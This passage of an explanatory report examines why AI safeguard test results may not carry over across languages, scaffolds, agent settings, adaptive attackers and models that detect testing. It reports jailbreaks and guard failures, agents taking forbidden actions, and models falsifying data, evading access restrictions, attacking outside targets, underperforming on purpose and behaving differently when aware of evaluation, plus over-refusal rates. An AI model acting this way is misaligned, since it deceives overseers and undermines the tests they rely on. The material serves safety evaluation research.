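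## How safeguard effects vary across users, languages and products

Suppose the hypothetical company's filter still lets through 2% of attacks in English, but 30% of the attacks on the new agent are in languages the testers never tried. The English attacks add 1.4 percentage points to the overall success rate (0.7 × 2). In the other languages, last year's results are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be from 1.4% to 31.4%. More tests in English would not narrow this range.

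Kaur argues more generally that a test with no harmful results puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. The developer can't extend that bound to deployment without an assumption linking the test to deployment, because the harm could be concentrated in a kind of request that is rare in the test and common in use. For a safeguard, that assumption is usually constancy.

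A direct check on constancy measures the safeguard's effect in both populations by comparing harm rates with and without it. Most studies of how safety varies measure only the harm rate with the safeguard on, which can be misleading. Suppose a model writes such poor Swahili that only 4% of Swahili attacks would succeed without a filter, compared with 40% of English attacks. A filter that blocks half of the otherwise successful attacks in Swahili and 95% of those in English would give a harm rate of 2% in both languages.

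### Benchmark prompts and ordinary requests

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She used two methods to measure how similar the texts were. TF-IDF compares their words and gives more weight to unusual ones. The other method uses a neural network to convert each text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

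| Method | Benchmark prompts with each other | Benchmark prompts with real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words (TF-IDF) | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning (neural network) | 0.19 | 0.055 |

By either method, benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. By two further measures, AdvBench and HarmBench differ from each other about as much as they differ from the real queries, so a developer cannot learn what ordinary use looks like by combining the two benchmarks.

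This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it may seem, because most people ask chatbots for harmless things, so a set of harmful requests should look different from ordinary traffic. Kaur stresses that her comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and the resemblance may be close. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. She also did not measure how often models gave harmful answers to the real queries. Her comparison shows that developers need to justify the linking assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is false.

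The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in use. For agents, part of the reason is that many tests record only whether the agent finished its task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which this score was misleading. For example, customer-service agents charged or refunded people more than double the correct amount, and software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed one coding benchmark. These examples do not concern safeguards, but a safety test that records only the final result can similarly miss a harmful step.

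### The software around the model

Many safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and score the reply. Products usually place the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up its work or checks its answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions in four configurations:

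- Direct: the model receives the question and replies.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

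The study collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini, so the results for Gemini 3 Pro do not include sycophancy. The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct configuration and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
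| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, the researcher set an equivalence margin of 2 points in either direction, much as investigators set the margin of a non-inferiority trial. On average, ReAct and the critic passed the equivalence test, so the direct results carried over well to both, but map-reduce clearly failed it.

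The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post on the same experiment, reports that Opus went from 49% to 32% and Llama 4 from 11% to 30%. Anyone who used one model's result to predict the other's would have got the direction wrong.

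Some of the damage from map-reduce may be a measurement error. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a check of 150 cases, at most five of the sub-questions at any one position included the options. The model then had to answer an open question and match its answer to the options at the end.

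Question format can change the score even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models answered matched questions with and without multiple choice. The share of unbiased answers was 94% with multiple choice and 99% without it, and the share of non-sycophantic answers was 34% with it and 53% without it. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these gaps do not show that the models behaved less safely in one of them. A developer who sees a lower score in a new product would likewise struggle to tell whether a weaker safeguard or a different test caused it.

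The post on the experiment also reports that government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers from the replies and how long they let the replies run. The researcher, who trained in medicine, compares this to three laboratories getting different results from the same blood sample.

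*Safety Under Scaffolding* measured how often models with safety training gave safe answers, but did not compare them with the same models without that training. The closest it came to testing a safeguard on and off was with the critic, which is meant to catch unsafe or inaccurate answers. The critic's effect ranged from a gain of 3.8 points for Llama 4 to a loss of 3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2. A company that tested the critic on Llama 4 and then installed it in a product built on GPT-5.2 would have expected an improvement but seen a decline.

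### Languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in six languages. The author took 100 harmful requests in English from HarmBench and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He dropped the 25 requests about copyright because the model reproduced song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, so on those requests it would have looked safer in Yoruba only because its Yoruba was poor. The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe replies in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages.

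An automated judge labelled these replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a much higher figure from another test of the same model, which complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 7 of 75 (9%) in the translational note. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and in the 2025 test the researchers translated the replies back into English before scoring them. Both tests found more harm in Yoruba than the note found in English, but neither figure is a sound basis for predicting a product's harm rate.

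The translational note compares English-only testing with two failures in medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA excluded women who could become pregnant from most early-phase drug trials, so the data on doses, benefits and side effects came mostly from men. The second failure involved pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

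The pulse oximeter is the better parallel for a safeguard that works less well in some languages, because researchers measured the device's accuracy in both groups and found a difference. Excluding women from trials left doctors without evidence, but did not show that any particular drug worked differently in women. Finding an effect modifier may not be enough, however, since researchers had documented the oximeter problem in 2005 and nobody had fixed it.

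Government AI institutes have run a larger multilingual test of two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Native speakers checked the translations, and human reviewers decided whether each reply was acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model.

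On privacy, English replies were acceptable less often than replies in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The institutes found that an automated judge disagreed with their human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, enough to create a false difference between languages. The exercise measured the harm rate only with the models' safety training in place.

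Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight newer open models in up to 60 languages. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers replaced the harmful words with blanks, translated the rest, and filled in the blanks in the new language. They also made localised versions that named, for example, an extremist group or historical event from the relevant culture. The table shows how often six of the models complied with harmful requests based on HarmBench, and how often they refused similar but harmless ones.

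| Model | Complied, original English | Complied, translated | Complied, localised | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

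Olmo refused every harmful request in English but complied with about one in seven translated ones, so an English test would have been badly misleading. Qwen3.5 almost never complied in any language, so for that model an English test would have been a good guide. GPT-OSS was about as consistent across languages, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

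Llama 3.3 had its highest harm rate in English. The lower rate in other languages may mean that it refused more often or that it was less able to give useful harmful answers, and the harm rate alone does not show which. The translated requests also came in several rewordings, while the English column contains only the original prompts, so wording may explain part of the difference.

### Guards that read a translated request

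A filter is easier to study than safety training because researchers can count what it blocks. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) come closest to directly testing constancy across languages. They studied guards, models that inspect an agent's next action and decide whether to allow it. They used 1,220 recorded agent steps, such as sending a message or making a payment, of which 352 were unsafe. They translated the user's original request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and left everything else unchanged.

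Without a guard, all 352 unsafe steps would go ahead, so a guard's safeguard effect is the share it blocks. Because the steps are the same in every language, the unprotected rate is also the same. The researchers included a "placebo", the English request with slightly different spacing, to find out how often a guard changed its decision for no good reason.

The table shows how many percentage points some guards' blocking rates changed by when the request was in Turkish or Amharic instead of English.

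| Guard | Unsafe steps blocked, Turkish | Unsafe steps blocked, Amharic | Safe steps blocked, Turkish | Safe steps blocked, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −4.3 | −7.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | −3.4 | −3.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +0.3 | +1.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nemotron Nano let through about seven more of every 100 unsafe steps when the request was in Amharic. Every statistically clear increase of this kind was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Some larger open guards instead blocked more safe steps. That would annoy users without making the agent more dangerous, so a developer who looked only at harm would miss it.

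Constancy held well for the strongest guards. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change in German, French or Turkish, though the researchers did not test it in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages, and also when the researchers removed the user's request, so it was apparently judging only the action. This makes a guard robust to language, but it could misjudge actions whose safety depends on the request, such as a payment that the user may or may not have ordered.

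A small average change can also hide a severe failure. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed an instruction in English and 92% when the same instruction was in Turkish. The test translated only the user's request and left the web pages, files and earlier messages that the agent had read unchanged, so the results do not show how these guards would perform if everything were in Amharic.

*SEALGuard* (2025) instead translated the harmful prompts. Three existing guardrails stopped a smaller share of unsafe prompts when the test included nine Southeast Asian languages than when it used English alone. This share again measures the safeguard effect, so a drop in it is more direct evidence that constancy can fail than a higher harm rate would be.

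### Long conversations

A long conversation can be riskier than a short one even if the safeguard works equally well throughout, because each extra reply, like each extra attempt at an attack, is another chance of a harmful result. A developer can allow for this with simple arithmetic, but allowing for a safeguard that weakens as the conversation goes on is harder.

In a statement about ChatGPT users in distress, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. The statement is useful because OpenAI has access to real conversations and the admission does not make its product look good. OpenAI does not specify in the statement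 how long a conversation must be for this to happen or how much the protection falls.

OpenAI later tested a new safeguard for such cases, which gives ChatGPT short summaries of earlier signs of danger. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% where the user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, the gains were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm, according to Neuronfeed, a news site that summarised the announcement.

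These figures compare results with and without the summaries, so they measure a safeguard effect, which seems to depend on both the kind of danger and the kind of conversation. But percentage improvements are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 52% improvement could mean a rise in safe replies from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 91%. The tests also do not compare short conversations with long ones.

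The effects of language and conversation length may combine. The translational note cites MM-ART, an automated test in which the same models had up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. Because language and length changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

Agents can work for much longer than most conversations last. OpenAI describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff noticed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI gives no failure rates, but the earlier tests clearly did not cover this new way of using a model.

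### From chat to agents

The hypothetical company's biggest change is from a chatbot to an agent. Several studies have tested the same model on matching requests in both settings. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chatbot format and 3% of the same requests in an agent format. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused less often when they had tools available, and even less often when they had to use them.

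An agent may accept a harmful request and then fail to carry it out, so fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined what agents did. The researchers gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as chat and then with tools for actions such as making a bank transfer or changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval.

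| Model | Refused in chat | Took a forbidden action with tools | Took a forbidden action after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column covers only the requests that a model refused in chat. Qwen3 took a forbidden action on about half of these, so its refusals in chat were a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. For Command R the figure was 10%, partly because the model seldom used its tools. It used them for 11% of the harmful requests, and took a forbidden action every time. A small update that made the model more likely to use tools could therefore make it much more dangerous, even if its safety training stayed the same.

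Mistral, Gemma and Command R failed less often as agents than as chatbots. Mistral, for example, failed to refuse 56% of requests in chat but took a forbidden action on only 35% with tools. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of failure. The researchers also had to reword the requests to mention the tools, which alone could have affected the results.

A second joint exercise by government institutes seems to show a larger drop in safety. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, compared with acceptable-reply rates of 85% and 74% in the earlier chat exercise.

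Much of this gap may come from differences in the two exercises' tasks, models and scoring rather than from safeguards. The agent exercise counted some harmless failures against the models, such as refusing a legitimate task or being unable to use a tool. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes treat the comparison as only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. They found no consistent pattern by language, as only one of the two models did better in English.

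None of these comparisons between chat and agents measured a safeguard effect, because researchers cannot simply switch off a model's refusal training. But Gupta and colleagues did vary one safeguard that is easy to remove, a set of safety reminders in the model's standing instructions. Among requests that Llama 3.1 had refused in chat, the reminders reduced forbidden actions from 37% to 11%. For Mistral, the reduction was only from 25% to 23%. If a developer had assumed that the effect measured on Llama would hold for Mistral, nearly all of the expected protection would have been missing. The relative effect deviation λ would have been about −0.9, whether the developer used differences or logarithms of ratios.

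These estimates are rough. Each percentage comes from at most 128 requests, and the reminders may also have changed which requests the models refused in chat, so the two groups may not match exactly. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, supports the general finding. In that study, the wording of the standing instructions changed the safety of six leading models' actions by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

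The same study also tested controls that enforce rules while an agent runs. These reduced information leaks for all six models, which is some evidence that a safeguard outside the model can carry over from one model to another. The controls did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted forbidden actions, so the protection depended on the controls catching each attempt.

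## Attackers and models that respond to testing

Attackers learn to get round safeguards. They can see that a model has refused a request, try something else and tell others what worked. Warfarin can also become less useful, but because patients, doses or other treatments change, not because blood clots adapt to the drug.

The nearest medical case is antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread, so using the drug can make it less effective for later patients. Suppose 40% of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 90% recover with an antibiotic. If resistant bacteria later cause 30% of infections, the recovery rate on the drug falls to 75% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40). The drug's effect shrinks from 50 percentage points to 35, so the relative effect deviation λ is −0.3.

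Attackers adapt differently from bacteria. Bacteria become resistant through chance mutations or by picking up genes from other bacteria, whereas an attacker can study a particular safeguard, work out a way past it and publish the method the same day. Developers can also respond faster than drug companies, since changing a filter may take days and developing a new antibiotic takes years. Some AI models also behave differently because they are being tested, which bacteria do not do.

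### New attacks after release

The hypothetical filter cut successful attacks from 40% to 2%. Suppose someone finds a method after its release that succeeds 40% of the time whether the filter is on or off. If a tenth of attackers adopt it, the success rate with the filter rises to 5.8% and the safeguard effect falls from 38 points to 34.2. If half adopt it, the success rate is 21% and the effect is 19 points. Repeating last year's 1,000 attempts would still give 2%, because they don't include the new method.

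This is why the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends regular reassessment. In its 2025 article *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI also predicts that more people will try to evade safeguards once a system is in use.

AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they have tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. So the safeguard effect is close to zero for an attacker who has such a jailbreak, even if the safeguard stops nearly everyone else.

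When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, it found jailbreaks that it would have missed if it had relied on old attacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first repeated jailbreaks that it knew from earlier testing and found no material loss of protection. Systematic variations on known attacks also produced no working exploits on a cyberattack benchmark. But a search for new methods turned up more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

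The new jailbreaks may be hard for outsiders to find. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary attackers cannot see. Four outside red-teaming firms, which also had more access than ordinary users, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

### Training on known tests

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or because its questions end up in the text they collect from the web. Scores on those questions may then rise without an equal improvement elsewhere. Kaur distinguishes a model that has learned to refuse particular wordings from one that reliably avoids the underlying harm. She recommends that developers report the gap between the success rates of known attacks and new families of attack, and that independent bodies keep some test sets private.

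OpenAI partly followed this approach with Astra. It used automated attackers to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker whose prompts it had kept out of training. OpenAI published only the combined scores. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts overall, so even if it refused every prompt from the other attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the held-out attacker.

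| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Astra refused | Lowest possible rate for Astra on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Familiarity with the attackers therefore cannot explain most of Astra's score. But in the worst case, the held-out cyber attacks succeeded 17% of the time, twice the combined rate of 8.5%.

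The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is less reliable. The attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Prompts written to defeat Astra would presumably make Astra look worse too. A developer who compares an old model with a new one on an old set of attacks may therefore see a large improvement mostly because the attacks were written to defeat the old model.

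OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that changed their approach over several turns of conversation. It had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Both tests covered only the model's own refusals, not the filters in the finished product.

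Another way to rule out training on a test is to write the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for Astra with a set of workplace tasks in which the model runs into a warning or an access restriction. Astra tried to get round the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes.

The clearest evidence of contamination, where a model has already seen material from a test, comes from a test of a dangerous capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new version of the benchmark that OpenAI built from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra still did much better than its predecessor. This shows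 that the improvement was real, although the perfect score may have been inflated. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, but in a safeguard test it makes the protection look stronger than it is.

### Models that detect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers usually measure awareness by looking for mentions of testing in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are different, so a model that never mentions tests may still recognise them.

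Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra before release, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

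A model's ability to recognise tests could distort a comparison between versions. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 10% of attacks when they do not recognise a test and to 2% when they do. If the older model recognises 27.7% of tests, its measured harm rate is 7.8%. If the newer one recognises 41.1%, its measured rate is 6.7%. The newer model looks safer, but in real use, where neither has much reason to suspect a test, both have a harm rate of about 10%.

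The distortion is smaller when a test looks more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last turn of each conversation with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness might.

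Much of the evidence that awareness changes behaviour is correlational. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their reasoning or reply mentioned a test, although the pattern varied between prompts. A blatantly harmful request might cause a model both to suspect a test and to refuse. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested are more convincing. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments in which such alterations changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

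Another approach is to tell models that they are being evaluated. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), this made models distort information less and take fewer risky actions. It also shifted them slightly towards deliberate underperformance, which can look like caution but leads testers to underestimate what a model can do.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test exaggerates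 the danger, but AISI does not yet know whether this is the case.

Developers therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every harm rate, and they cannot easily predict which results it affects. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that how often the model mentioned testing varied between tasks with no clear pattern. AISI had earlier searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests on various models and found no reasoning about deliberate underperformance, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

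The direction of the error also depends on the safeguard. If a model is more cautious during tests, refusal training looks more effective than it is. A separate filter may look less effective than it is, because the model's caution lowers the harm rate even with the filter off, leaving less harm for the filter to prevent.

### Updates and learning after release

A model may also change after its test. OpenAI notes that its latest scores for older models may come from later versions and differ from the scores it published at launch. Some safeguards have to change with the model. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, and it has to train them separately for each model because the patterns differ. A company cannot assume that such a classifier will have the same effect on the next model.

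Developers now usually train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so a test result describes a fixed version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. In one scenario, a coding assistant refuses some security questions, and many of the users who object have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns that objections usually mean it should have helped, and refuses less often, even though nobody set out to attack it. Testing it continuously might not solve the problem, because the model could also learn from the tests. Oxford AIGI says this kind of learning has not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and may be some way off.

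### Safeguards improve too

Both attackers and developers adapt. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, and it runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks. A safeguard effect can therefore grow after the first test, which would make λ positive.

The best evidence of such growth comes from AISI, which tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests related to biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method.

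This progress was uneven. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same systems for other harmful requests. Some very recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to how much work developers put into them.

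The developer also has to be able to make the improvements. When a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can run their own copies, whose weaknesses the company cannot fix. Attackers can then keep learning while the safeguard stays the same.

If the hypothetical company moves last year's filter to its agent unchanged, it gains nothing from improvements elsewhere in the industry, and attackers have had a year to study the filter. If the company has updated the filter, it may well work better, but the 38-point effect was measured on the old version. That figure is a cautious estimate for the new version only if the company has evidence that its updates have kept up with the attacks.

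### Success rates and attacker effort

If the effect itself keeps changing, a developer might look for another quantity that stays the same, such as the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. This rate is easy to measure again, and a sudden rise is a good warning that an update has broken something. But it can fall because developers have trained on the attacks, and it can stay low while real attackers move on to other methods. It is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find a successful attack. The jailbreaks AISI found for its two systems worked about equally well, so the success rate of the best attack would not have shown the 40-fold difference in the effort needed to find them.

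The effort an attack takes is a closer measure of what a safeguard does in practice, since most safeguards delay determined attackers instead of stopping them. In the example safety case described earlier, AISI and its partners use effort to estimate how much safeguards would deter misuse. Someone who would give up after an hour is no threat to a system that takes seven hours to break, provided that attackers can't reuse each other's work.

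Attackers usually do not have to find a weakness themselves. The 10-minute attack was quick partly because the weakness was already public. If an expert spends seven hours finding a method and a thousand people copy it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. A measurement of seven hours can therefore quickly become obsolete, even if neither the safeguard nor the average attacker's skill changes.

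Better tools also reduce the effort an attack takes. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a poor measure of difficulty. Computing time is an alternative measure. In one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on one chip. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the attackers. OpenAI adds that more efficient attackers now allow better testing with the same computing, so an hour of computing time will not produce the same amount of attack next year.

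The result also depends on who is attacking. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did, while testers who can see a system's internal rules may need less time than an equally skilled outsider. A successful jailbreak also may not give an attacker anything useful, because AISI's measure of compliance does not assess whether the answers are accurate or a novice could follow them. Anyone who reuses a measurement of attack effort needs to know when the test took place, what skills, tools and access the attackers had, and whether a working method has since become public.

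## Whether the earlier test could have found a failure

Suppose another company tests its own filter on 520 harmful prompts and gets no harmful replies, but never runs the prompts with the filter off. The prompts may have been too weak to get a harmful reply from any system, so the result may not show that this filter is better than the hypothetical one in the earlier example, which let through 2% of attacks.

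Whether the earlier test could have found a failure is a question of assay sensitivity, which arises even in placebo-controlled trials. According to the FDA's edition of ICH E10, when a drug fails to beat placebo, either the drug does not work or the study could not have shown that it does. Likewise, a red-team campaign that finds no failures is evidence for a safeguard only if it would probably have exposed a bad one.

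### What a clean result rules out

If a system gives harmful replies to a share p of prompts like those in the test, and the n test replies are independent, the chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur uses this formula to calculate how often a test would miss the harm.

| True harm rate | Clean result, 520 prompts | Clean result, 2,100 prompts | Clean result, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
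| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A test with 520 prompts will almost always find at least one failure if the harm rate is 1 in 100, but more often than not it will find none if the rate is 1 in 1,000. At that lower rate, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

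The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 520 clean replies the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and for 2,100 it is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. If the second company's product received 100,000 similar requests a month, its clean test would be compatible with up to about 570 harmful replies a month.

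This bound applies to the harm rate with the filter on. It does not show how much the filter contributed, because the model might also have refused all 520 prompts without the filter.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound does not tell a developer how much safer to consider the system. For this, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Let p_u be the harm rate of an unsafe system and p_s the rate of an acceptable one, which she usually sets at half of p_u. For a clean result the ratio is

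Λ = (1 − p_u)ⁿ / (1 − p_s)ⁿ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose the test used 520 prompts, and the harm rate is 1% for an unsafe system and 0.5% for an acceptable system. The unsafe system would produce a clean result 0.54% of the time and the acceptable system 7.4% of the time, so Λ, the ratio of the two, is 0.073. After a clean result, someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. With harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and that chance would fall only from 50% to about 44%.

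To find the number of prompts needed to reach a target ratio τ, set Λ equal to τ and take logarithms:

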